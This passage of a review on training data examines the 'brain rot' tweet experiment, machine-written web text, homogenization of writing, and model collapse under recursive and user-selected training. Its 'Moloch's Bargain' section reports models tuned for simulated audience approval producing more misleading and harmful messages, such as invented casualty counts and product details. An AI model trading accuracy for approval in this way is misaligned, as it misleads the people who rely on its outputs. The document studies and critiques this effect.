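The first version of *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* called data quality "a causal driver of LLM capability decay" and treated the selection of data for continual pretraining as a safety problem. The revision adds "A Pilot Study on Twitter/X" to the title and says only that the social effects of data "could be" such a driver. It limits the findings to Twitter and the models studied, and notes that the experiment is not meant to imitate pretraining from scratch. Xing and colleagues also warn against assuming that data from Reddit, where posts tend to be longer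 and people discuss particular subjects in threads, would have the same effect.

The control tweets changed as well. In the first version they could have up to 500 reactions, while in the revision they have none. Comparing the results gives a rough indication that the findings on reasoning and long texts are more stable than those on safety and personality. With 20% junk, the science score moved only from 73.4 to 71.2 between versions and the long-text score from 88.5 to 89.7, but the risk score fell from 91.6 to 68.6. With 50% junk, the psychopathy score fell from 57.2 to 29.4. If a modest change in the control tweets can shift a score by more than 20 points, small differences in that score mean little.

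### Mixing social media posts with other text

All the mixtures in the brain-rot experiment consist entirely of tweets. Developers who use continual pretraining usually take more care, because training on a new kind of text can make a model lose abilities it had before (catastrophic forgetting). Ideally, they would train on all the old and new text together, but that would take too much compute, so they mix a sample of the old text into the new. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, describes this as a widely used and often effective remedy. For example, one team built a Japanese model by training Llama 2 on a mixture of Japanese and English, and the model's performance improved as the amount of data grew.

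*RedOne* describes a model trained on social media text with these precautions. The model's developers, at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, collected more than 100 billion tokens, including short comments, sarcasm and emotional posts. They combined posts with general text, filtered out incoherent and repetitive material, and ended up with 20 billion tokens, about 16,000 times the size of the junk set in the brain-rot experiment. They started from Qwen2.5, a model family Xing and colleagues also used, and trained at the same learning rate.

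The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on general tests rose from 63.0 to 63.8, and the 32-billion version's rose from 71.7 to 73.7. On a set of social media tasks, such as choosing hashtags and classifying posts, the smaller model's score rose from 52.9 to 66.9. Informal, emotional text can therefore help a model that has to handle such text.

The comparison with the brain-rot experiment isn't exact. RedOne's developers didn't select posts for being short and popular, and they tested the model after two further stages of training, one of which included long worked examples of reasoning that could have repaired any thought-skipping. The results show that a full training process can include a lot of social media text without lasting harm to the model, but they don't show which part of the process makes this possible.

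In live use, RedOne also raised the click rate by 15% on searches suggested after a user viewed a post, compared with a model tuned for that task alone. Its developers count this as an improvement, though more clicks don't necessarily mean users were better served.

### Adding or removing forum text

For pretraining from scratch, the most direct test is to train two models on corpora that differ only in whether they include social media text. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on the open corpus of that name, describes how such tests work. The corpus developers change one decision about the data, train a 1.2-billion-parameter model on the result, and compare it with a model trained on a standard corpus. Full training runs are too expensive even at that size, so they stop each run after at most 150 billion tokens.

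Reddit is a natural candidate for this kind of test. According to *OLMo* (2024), which describes a language model trained on Dolma, Reddit supplied about 80 billion of Dolma's three trillion tokens, or just under 3%, in 377 million documents. The average Reddit document had about 212 tokens, at least seven times as many as a junk tweet in the brain-rot experiment. Results for tweets may therefore be a poor guide to the forum text in Dolma.

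Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models from scratch on 25 corpora, including Dolma with and without Reddit. The largest models had a billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. The researchers mainly wanted to find out how well small experiments predict the results of larger ones. When they compared pairs of corpora, the one that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at a billion about 80% of the time. They released all the models, so other researchers can run further tests of Reddit's effect.

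A small effect would be hard to detect, however. Magnusson and colleagues trained the largest models three times on each corpus, and for some corpora the scores on most tests had a standard deviation of up to 2 points between runs. With that much noise, the average scores for two corpora would have to differ by about 3 points on a single test before the difference was clearly real. Removing 3% of the text may well have a smaller effect than that.

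The tests could also miss the most striking symptom of brain rot, the habit of skipping reasoning steps. They are multiple-choice, and the model's answer is the option it assigns the highest probability. It never has to write out any reasoning, so a model that skips steps could still do well.

Li and colleagues' results with ELI5 answers, and with a mixture that included Stack Exchange, are better evidence that forum text can help. The value of forum text seems to depend on the forum and the rest of the corpus.

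### From a million tokens to trillions

The brain-rot experiment differs from ordinary pretraining mainly in what other text accompanies the tweets. Its models trained on tweets, then on a few thousand instructions, before being tested. In pretraining, the same tweets would be scattered among encyclopedias, code and millions of ordinary web pages, so the model would keep training on other kinds of writing. It could learn that tweets are short and abrupt without writing that way by default. Labeling such text could further help the model separate its style from the default.

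Even a small share could amount to a lot of text. If short, popular tweets made up 1% of a 3.8-trillion-token corpus, a model would be trained on 38 billion tokens of them, about 10,000 times as many as in the experiment, even counting the three passes. Whether the amount or the share matters more is uncertain, because Xing and colleagues kept the total amount of training data constant, so both changed together. But the small effect of 20% junk and the RedOne results both suggest that a small share in a varied corpus would do little harm to reasoning.

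The share could also be higher in some corpora. Xing and colleagues calculate that social and user-generated text makes up about 17% of the Pile, an open corpus from 2020. But that category is broad, and most of it is unlikely to resemble viral tweets. Simple filters like C4's also exclude many short posts.

Long, fluent text written for engagement is more likely to get through filtering, but the experiment provides much less evidence about its effects. The closest evidence comes from the junk that GPT-4o-mini selected by content, which did no measurable harm to reasoning or long-text performance until it made up more than 80% of the tweets. None of the tests measured whether the models wrote more engagement bait or chose angrier subjects after training. A corpus could change a model's subjects and tone without affecting its science scores.

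The result applies most directly to a company that updates a finished model on its own platform's posts. If the company used a learning rate like the one in the experiment and mixed in no general text, even a million tokens could noticeably damage the model. The company could also make the damage worse by using its engagement data to select the most popular posts for the update.

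## How much web text is machine-written and how alike it is

The tweets in the brain-rot experiment dated from 2021 to 2023, so people probably wrote nearly all of them. A developer who crawls the web today will also collect machine-written text, meaning text that a language model generated or substantially edited. Published estimates of its share range from 10% to 50%, mainly because researchers counted different things.

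### Three estimates

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues ran 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl archives through a classifier trained to detect machine-written text. In the July 2026 archive, 10% of pages showed significant signs of machine writing. But a crawl contains many pages from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Among pages with a later publication date, the share was 35%.

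The second figure describes a small and probably unusual group of pages. According to the Pew Research Center, which published the study, only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, so the figure comes from at most about 1,500 pages. Fortune (2026) presented it as the share of all pages published since ChatGPT's release, which the data don't support.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* that about 35% of newly published websites were machine-written by mid-2025. They sampled English-language pages from August 2022 to May 2025, dating each page by the month in which the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of web pages, first saved it. They tested the longest paragraph on each page and dropped pages where it had fewer than 100 words.

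Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* gives the highest estimate. The marketing agency's study covers 55,400 English-language articles and list posts from Common Crawl that were published between January 2020 and March 2026. It counts an article as machine-written if most of its text is. The machine-written share reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

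| Estimate | What it counts | Machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues, all pages | Pages of any age in a July 2026 crawl | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues, dated pages | Pages in that crawl dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Websites first archived around mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Graphite | Articles and list posts published in early 2026 | 50% |

The first two rows are consistent if most of the crawl is old. For example, if the detector flags 35% of recent pages and 1% of older ones, it flags 10% overall when about a quarter of the pages are recent. If recent pages without dates are less often machine-written than those with dates, recent pages must make up more than a quarter of the crawl to reach the same 10%.

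The 35% figure for dated pages covers everything published since late 2022, including the first months, when machine-written text was still rare. Graphite's 50% covers only the newest articles. Graphite's figures average just under 40% over the whole period, assuming steady growth between the published numbers and the same number of articles each month. The remaining difference could be because Graphite included only articles with markup that helps search engines read them. Publishers who want search traffic are probably more likely to use both that markup and chatbots.

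For someone building a corpus from a single crawl, 10% is the most relevant figure, although filters will change it. The higher figures are relevant to later crawls, because even if the machine-written share of new articles stays at 50%, the share in the whole crawl will keep rising as new pages replace old ones.

### How detector errors affect the estimates

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. It flags some human writing and misses some machine-written text, so

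measured share = true share × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

Graphite ran three detectors on 15,700 articles published before ChatGPT existed, and they wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% as machine-written. Graphite also had three current models write 2,000 articles each, and the detectors missed 2% or fewer on average. With error rates this low, a measured share of 50% is very close to the true share. But Graphite didn't test machine-written articles that a person had edited afterwards, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* notes that many articles now have mixed authorship.

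False alarms matter more when the measured share is low. The detector that Bestvater and colleagues used flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. In 2026 it flagged 9.4% of pages on .com domains and 4.6% on .org domains, but only 1.0% on .edu and 0.8% on .gov. The .gov figure is about five of 669 pages, and all of them could be false alarms.

The gap between .com and .gov is too large for detector error to explain. Companies have a commercial reason to publish in bulk that universities and governments mostly lack. University and government sites may also have more old pages, and the comparison doesn't control for page age.

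Detectors are much less reliable for single pages than for totals. Pew Research Center compared the Pangram detector it used with a commercial detector from the same company on 62,370 pages. The two agreed on 96% of pages, but mostly on pages that neither flagged. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.61. Based on these two figures, slightly less than half of the pages flagged by at least one detector were flagged by both. A developer deleting machine-written pages would therefore remove a different set depending on which version they used.

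The estimates are also not fully independent, because all of them used a Pangram detector. Graphite ran detectors from Copyleaks and GPTZero as well and found a similar trend.

### LinkedIn and other platforms

Pangram's own estimates for social media call for extra caution because the company sells AI detection and its sample consists of posts that users of its browser extension happened to see. Hutchinson reports that Pangram flagged 41% of long-form posts on LinkedIn.

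The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports that Pangram flagged close to half of the long articles on X as generated or assisted by AI, and about 10% of long posts on Substack, a newsletter platform. It also reports that 98% of Reddit replies were human-written. The Reddit figure matters for quality filters like the one Li and colleagues built, because they used ELI5 answers, which are Reddit replies, as examples of good text.

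Pangram flagged 13.8% of all the items it scanned, according to its post as quoted in *As social networks fill up with AI slop*. LinkedIn accounted for a third of the items but nearly two-thirds of those flagged, so the rate for the other four platforms must be about 8%.

A LinkedIn executive announced that the site would detect such posts and rank them lower. PPC Land reports that Pangram's detector flagged the announcement as AI-generated. LinkedIn also says it blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comments every day, according to a July article about the site's new tool for reporting "AI slop" (Fortune, 2026).

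### Why publishers use models

The simplest reason to publish machine-written articles is that they cost less. Graphite puts the price of a human-written article in the hundreds of dollars. Suppose an article earns $5 on average, from advertising or from a platform that pays creators for the attention they attract. A publisher who pays a writer $200 loses $195, while one who pays ten cents for a model's output makes $4.90. (The $5 and the ten cents are invented.) Machine-written articles can therefore be profitable even when hardly anyone reads them.

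Low cost also makes experimenting easier. Upworthy's editors wrote up to 25 headlines per story by hand, but a model can write hundreds, and a publisher can keep whichever style gets the most clicks. The publisher then adapts to the ranking faster, through the same process described earlier.

In a separate study, Graphite found that machine-written articles largely fail to appear in Google's search results or ChatGPT's answers, and it suspects that this is why their share stopped growing. Graphite drew its sample from Common Crawl, however, so these articles are still being crawled and can end up in a training corpus even if they find few readers.

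Posts can also reach a chatbot's users without being in its training data, because chatbots search the web. Axios' *LinkedIn is becoming a top source for AI chatbots* cites data from Profound, a marketing company, showing that LinkedIn has become the site chatbots cite most often when answering professional questions. Posts, articles and newsletters account for 35% of ChatGPT's citations of LinkedIn. The data don't include how many of the cited pieces were machine-written.

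### Models tuned to win an audience

A publisher could go further and train a model on its audience's reactions. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from political candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay truthful.

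For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different personalities, and each picked a favorite. El and Zou trained the model to produce the message the majority preferred, using the same −log p measure as in pretraining. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments on both messages. GPT-4o then checked new messages for false or harmful content. The table shows results for the second version. A 50% win rate would mean the audience liked the tuned and original models' messages equally.

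| Task and model | Win rate against original model | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Qwen's social media posts changed the most, with El and Zou reporting a 188.6% increase in misleading ones. In one example, the source article reports at least 78 deaths from a bombing in Quetta, but the tuned model's post gives the number as 80. In a sales example, the tuned model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Both models also produced more populist rhetoric in campaign statements and more encouragement of harmful behavior in social media posts.

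However, Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more often, so engagement and accuracy don't always conflict, even in this simulation. The abstract's summary of the other tasks is also misleading. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from the first training method and the rise from the second. The first method produced the larger sales gain but increased deception by only 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs a gain by Llama with harms by Qwen.

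Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly won more often. This suggests that some of the change comes from further training itself rather than from what the audience liked. El and Zou compare the tuned models with the untuned originals, so their results can't separate the two causes.

The audience was also a language model. El and Zou tested one result on people, who preferred the tuned Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), about as often as the simulated customers did. They didn't run a human test for social media, where the rise in false content was largest. The experiment shows that training for approval can make a model less truthful, but not how often this would happen with real users.

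### Measuring how alike texts are

Homogenization means that texts by different authors or models become more alike. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) lists claims, themes, examples, narrative elements and phrasing as features that can become more alike. Researchers usually group these similarities into three kinds: lexical (word choice), stylistic (how sentences are built and punctuated) and semantic (ideas and subjects).

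To measure semantic similarity, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compare two lists a and b by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching items in the two lists, and the bottom corrects for how large the numbers are. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. For example, the lists (1, 0) and (1, 1) score 0.71. Different embedding models give different scores, so scores from studies that use different models can't be compared directly.

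Text can become more alike in some ways and less alike in others. A study described in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) found that training a model to follow instructions made its vocabulary more varied but its sentence structures and meanings less varied. Variety within a text also differs from variety between texts, since a thousand essays could all use the same rich vocabulary.

### Six tests on new websites

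Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web changed as machine-written text spread. For each month, they measured the machine-written share of their sample and six properties of its pages, then calculated how strongly each property correlated with that share. They also asked American adults whether they believed each change was happening. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one measured if the property and the machine-written share were unrelated.

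| Expected change | Measure | Correlation | p-value | Adults who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas more alike | Semantic similarity | 0.47 | 0.004 | 61% |
| Tone more positive | Share of positive pages | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72% |
| Styles more alike | Shared three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83% |
| More false claims | Share of claims that checkers refuted | −0.19 | 0.27 | 75% |
| Fewer links to sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 70% |
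| More padding | How far a page can be compressed | −0.02 | 0.89 | 61% |

Only the first two changes were statistically significant. The change that people most expected, a loss of individual style, was not.

The four other results are weak evidence that nothing changed. With about 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.34 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate change in style. Shared three-character sequences are also a crude measure of style, because they depend on a page's subject too. For factual accuracy, 50 people each checked claims from five pages. At most 250 pages were therefore checked, or fewer than eight per month, which is too few to detect a small change in the error rate.

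The two significant results have a different weakness. Anything that rose steadily between 2022 and 2025 would correlate with the machine-written share, whether or not one caused the other. Comparing machine-written pages directly with the others avoids this problem. The machine-written pages had an average positive sentiment score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for the others. Their average similarity to one another was also 33% higher, at 0.070 compared with 0.053.

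Both similarity scores are close to zero because two random web pages usually have nothing to do with each other. If 35% of pages are machine-written, only 12% of random pairs consist of two such pages. If all other pairs are as dissimilar as human-written pages are, the average similarity across the web rises by just 4%. Machine-written pages could also be more alike because many of them advertise similar products. To find out whether models reduce the range of ideas on a subject, researchers have to compare texts on the same subject.

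### Different models, similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how alike language models' answers are. They chose 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from each of many models, using settings that allow plenty of randomness. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

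Some answers shared exact phrases. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, both began descriptions of a phone case with "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share training data or have trained on one another's output, but they didn't test either explanation.

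Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a similarity score of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject, a format and many words, so Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

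In the original data, 61% of all pairs of answers scored above 0.8, even with settings meant to increase variety. That is two to three times as many, so some convergence remains after the correction. The river metaphor was also common in the reanalysis, appearing in 90% of the answers from 43 of the original study's models and 81% of answers from 15 other models. The study's second main metaphor, time as a weaver, appeared in only 3% of the original answers.

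Neither study shows that models are more alike than people. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a group of people given the same request might do so nearly as often as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up on them because they suspected most had come from language models.

They also found that when they asked a model to answer as a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea appeared in about 35% of the answers they could classify, down from 48%. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, though. The models evidently can produce less common ideas, but a user who types a plain request will usually get the common one.

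### Writing with a model's help

Most people who use a chatbot for writing contribute something of their own, which could preserve variety. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) tested this with GPT-4, a much older model than today's, by asking 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. A third worked alone, a third could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing about the groups.

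Access to five ideas raised the ratings for novelty by 8% and for usefulness, which included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story, by 9%. The least creative writers, as measured by a word test, gained the most, and the most creative gained almost nothing. But the stories in both groups with access to GPT-4 were more alike. On a 100-point scale, each story's similarity to the rest of its group rose by 0.9 points with one idea and 0.7 with five. These increases are larger than they look, because the scores of stories written without help spanned only about 8 points.

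Each writer therefore gained from the model while the collection as a whole, which is what matters for a training corpus, became less varied.

Later research has found the same effect outside the laboratory. In 2023 the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before users in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used the delay to estimate the tool's effect:

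effect = (change in the three countries) − (change in Australia)

The subtraction removes anything that affected all four countries, such as the growing use of ChatGPT. This works only if petitions would otherwise have developed in parallel, as they had before the tool arrived.

The average similarity between petitions rose by 0.056, or 23%, even though the vocabulary within individual petitions became more varied. The share of different words in a stretch of text rose by about 6%, and the median petition became 54 words longer. A developer who checked only the vocabulary of individual documents would have concluded that variety had increased.

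Independent raters judged petitions created with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive, but these petitions were no more likely to attract a comment or ten signatures. The same was true among people who wrote petitions both before and after the tool arrived, so an influx of less committed users doesn't explain the result.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) reviews studies that found writing assistants can steer people toward opinions the model tends to generate and can move culturally distinctive writing toward styles more common in the model's training data. Both effects reduce text that was already rare, and repeated training on model output can make this loss worse.

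### Are people adopting models' wording?

People who read a lot of machine-written text might start to write like it without using a model themselves. Some expressions typical of chatbots have certainly become more common in web pages published since ChatGPT's release. Bestvater and colleagues found that between early 2023 and 2026, the use of a group of words including "delve" and "tapestry" rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000 words, em dashes from 6 to 11, and the "it's not just X, it's Y" construction from 0.9 to 2.4.

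These counts include the machine-written pages, which could account for the whole increase. Most of the rise in vocabulary came early, with the rate reaching 21 by late 2023 and 26 by mid-2024. That looks more like people pasting in a chatbot's output than a gradual change in habits.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes a study in which Sourati and colleagues used 880,000 texts to examine how language models affect writing. The texts kept their core content but became more uniform and less complex. This too could result from people letting a model edit their drafts. The studies of headlines and comments showed that English changed in similar ways before chatbots existed, so a change after 2022 isn't necessarily due to models.

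Unscripted speech would be a better test, because people mostly talk without a chatbot's draft in front of them. If words that models favor became more common in conversation soon after each new model appeared, while similar words did not, imitation would be the most likely explanation. The distinction matters for a training corpus because a developer could in principle remove machine-written pages, but not a habit that people have picked up from them.

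### Sameness from models and sameness from ranking

Engagement ranking can also make texts alike, since writers who compete for the same likes tend to copy whatever works. Its effect is hard to separate from that of language models in recent web text because the two grew together. Change.org is one of the few clean cases, because access to its drafting tool differed between countries for eleven weeks. Corpus and colleagues can therefore attribute the added similarity to the model. The answers that Jiang and colleagues collected are another clean case, because they were never ranked by a feed or rewarded by readers.

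A comparable test of ranking would change how a platform orders posts for some writers while keeping everyone's writing tools the same. The experiment with Reddit's Gold Award came close, but it tested an award rather than a ranking, and it found that individuals repeated themselves, not that they became more alike.

The direction of a change can also help identify its cause. Brady and colleagues found that people learn to post what their audience rewards, so sameness caused by ranking should vary with the audience. Sameness caused by models should appear across platforms and subjects, wherever people use the same few chatbots.

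Machine-written websites are about twice as positive in tone as others, by the measure that Dolezal and colleagues used. By contrast, negative headlines drew more engagement at Upworthy, and Twitter's ranking favored angry tweets. The positive tone is therefore more likely to come from how developers train chatbots than from engagement ranking, although a company's web page and a political tweet would differ in tone anyway.

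Language models sometimes spread a style that engagement had already produced. On Change.org, petitions written with access to an AI writing tool resembled the successful petitions of earlier years in length, vocabulary and reading level. Those features had predicted signatures and comments when only some petitions had them. Once the tool made them common, petitions became more alike but got no more support than before.

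## What happens when models train on outputs that users have selected

If petitions from Change.org's drafting tool enter a training corpus, the next model will learn partly from an earlier model's text. If the corpus also favors petitions that readers liked, the model will learn from readers' choices too. Training on model output tends to remove rare content, whether or not anyone likes it. Selecting for what readers like can change a corpus much faster.

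### How rare content disappears

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) traces model collapse to three kinds of error. The main one is sampling error, which occurs because any finite set of texts can miss something rare. A model may also be too simple to represent its training data, and the training procedure may fit the data imperfectly. When each model is trained on the previous model's output, errors carry over and new ones are added.

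Sampling error can remove content even if every model learns perfectly. Suppose each model writes 1,000 texts and the next model trains only on those. If a subject appears in a share q of the model's writing, the chance that all 1,000 texts miss it is

(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰

In a random sample of 1,000 model outputs, the chance that a subject is missing is about 0.004% if it makes up 1% of all outputs, and 37% if it makes up 0.1%. If each model trains only on the previous model's outputs, no later model can learn about a subject once it is missing. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare content early model collapse. In late collapse, the output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

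If the chain runs long enough, one kind of text takes over. Each kind's chance of taking over equals its original share, so bait that starts at 10% has a 10% chance of taking over and a 90% chance of vanishing. Sampling error therefore doesn't favor bait. It also acts slowly in a large corpus. With 1,000 texts per round, the bait takes over or vanishes after about 650 rounds on average, and that number grows in proportion to the size of the corpus.

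Real models also make the other two kinds of error, which can do damage much sooner. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model then continued each 64-token passage with 64 tokens of its own, the next model trained on those continuations, and the process repeated. They measured perplexity on test text (e raised to the average −log p, so lower is better). Fine-tuning on real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34, and training on model output alone then raised it by 20 to 28 points. When each round included a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

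One test passage was about the builders of medieval church towers. The first model continued it with a muddled account of church architecture. The ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

Shumailov and colleagues may have sped up the decline by generating text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling at random and so tends to leave out unusual wording. When they penalized repeated phrases, the models did even worse.

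### Replacing old data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues discarded most or all of the original text in each round. On the web, new pages join old ones, and a developer can keep earlier crawls. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data with keeping all of it. The difference is clearest in linear models, which are simple enough to allow an exact answer. If the first model, trained on real data, has a squared error of E, the error after n rounds is

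replacing the data: E × n

keeping all the data: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. When a developer keeps the data from every round, the new data in round i make up only 1/i of the total. Random errors in the new data therefore move the model 1/i as far, which adds 1/i² to the squared error.

A developer who keeps all the old data also has more data, which could explain the advantage. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered a third case, in which the developer discards the old data but generates a new set each round as large as the accumulated one would be. The table shows the error as a multiple of E, and the values in the middle column are approximate.

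| Round | Data replaced | Replaced by a growing amount of model output | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

More data helps, but the error still grows without limit if the original data is left out. The original data can be a very small share of the total, only 1% after 100 rounds. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs that mixing in natural data also mitigates collapse in several other kinds of statistical model.

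A developer with no original data would have to rapidly increase the amount of generated text with each round of training to keep the error under control. In an example from *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), where the method also has a small systematic error, the amount has to grow faster than the square of the round number, so the tenth round would need over a hundred times as much text as the first.

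Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, from scratch on simple children's stories. Replacing the stories with model output raised the test loss round after round, and the loss rose faster when sampling was less random. By the tenth round, one model wrote, "When she finished eating it, she tasted it all up." Keeping all the earlier stories and adding the new ones left the loss unchanged or lowered it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so even the "real" data were machine-written.

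Rare content can also disappear while the average error stays bounded. In a test with pictures of faces, models trained on all the accumulated data still produced both men and women but mostly stopped producing details such as glasses. The error still rose, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old.

### What counts as collapse

In their theoretical work, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" only for error that grows without limit. By that standard, a chain of models whose error levels off at 1.6 times the original hasn't collapsed, although every later model is worse than the first. They note that other researchers use the word for output that shrinks to a few types or becomes uniform, or for flaws that each model copies and enlarges.

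*Position* (2025), a paper about this confusion, argues that one researcher may count results as collapse that another would not. It recommends describing each way in which models get worse separately, which would help explain why some findings sound much more alarming than others. For example, *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof of "strong" collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The proof doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because a model can stop improving in this sense without getting worse every round.

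Another theoretical result sounds much more hopeful. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) studies exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. In these models, the standard fitting method always leads to collapse when the model is trained only on its own output, but adding a single outside data point can prevent it. A bell curve shows roughly why. Its width shrinks toward zero when it is repeatedly refitted to its own samples. If each round also includes a new outside value, and these values vary, they keep spreading the data out, so the width can't settle at zero.

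*Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism*, from King's College London, presents this finding, published in Physical Review Letters in May 2026, as a foundation for building future AI. But avoiding total collapse is a low standard, because the bell curve can keep some width and still end up far from the original data, and one outside page wouldn't preserve the thousands of rare subjects in a training corpus.

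Results from tests on language models are more mixed. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues put models through repeated rounds of continual pretraining and found that accuracy fell consistently when much of the data was synthetic. Realistic filtering of the synthetic text reduced the decline but didn't prevent it.

According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), earlier research found that stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains, and how the amount of training data changes. The paper also cites a 2026 result that biased selection of samples can speed up collapse. Readers' likes are one source of such bias.

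### When users choose among the outputs

The image generator Midjourney typically offers four images for each request, and the user can pick one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged images, so a model trained on it learns from users' favorites. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when developers repeat this process.

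In each round, the model produces K outputs and a user picks one. Every output x has a reward r(x), a number that stands for its appeal to users. The chance that the user picks output x is

e^r(x) / (sum of e^r over all K outputs)

The next model trains on the picks. Let p(x) be the share of x in the current model's output. If the next model learns the picks perfectly, x's new share is

p(x) × average of [K × e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + sum of e^r over the K − 1 other outputs)]

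The average is over all the sets of competitors that x could face. The multiplier can never exceed K, so offering users fewer options limits how fast a popular output can spread. When K is very large, the competitors are always a fair sample of the model's output, and the new share becomes

p(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the model's output)

Selection multiplies each text's share by its weight, e^r, and dividing by the average weight makes the shares add up to 100% again.

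Suppose bait makes up 10% of a model's output and has a selection weight of 2, while all other text has a weight of 1. With very large K, bait's new share is 0.10 × 2 / 1.1, or 18%. The table shows how the share grows if each model trains only on the outputs users picked from the previous model.

| Options per choice | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 21% | 34% |
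| 4 | 15% | 32% | 57% |
| Very many | 18% | 47% | 78% |

These figures don't depend on the size of the corpus, and they assume that no model makes mistakes. Selection alone can therefore change a corpus as much in a few rounds as sampling error would change even a small corpus in hundreds of rounds.

### The link to reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers often use people's ratings in post-training, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train the model to maximize

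average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where distance is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The higher β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point. The best solution multiplies each output's original share by e^(r/β) and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

When K is very large, each round of user selection multiplies an output's share by e^r. After t rounds, the total multiplier is e^(r × t), the same as in RLHF with β = 1/t. Five rounds of selection therefore have the same effect as RLHF with β = 0.2, even though no developer calculated a reward or trained the model to maximize one.

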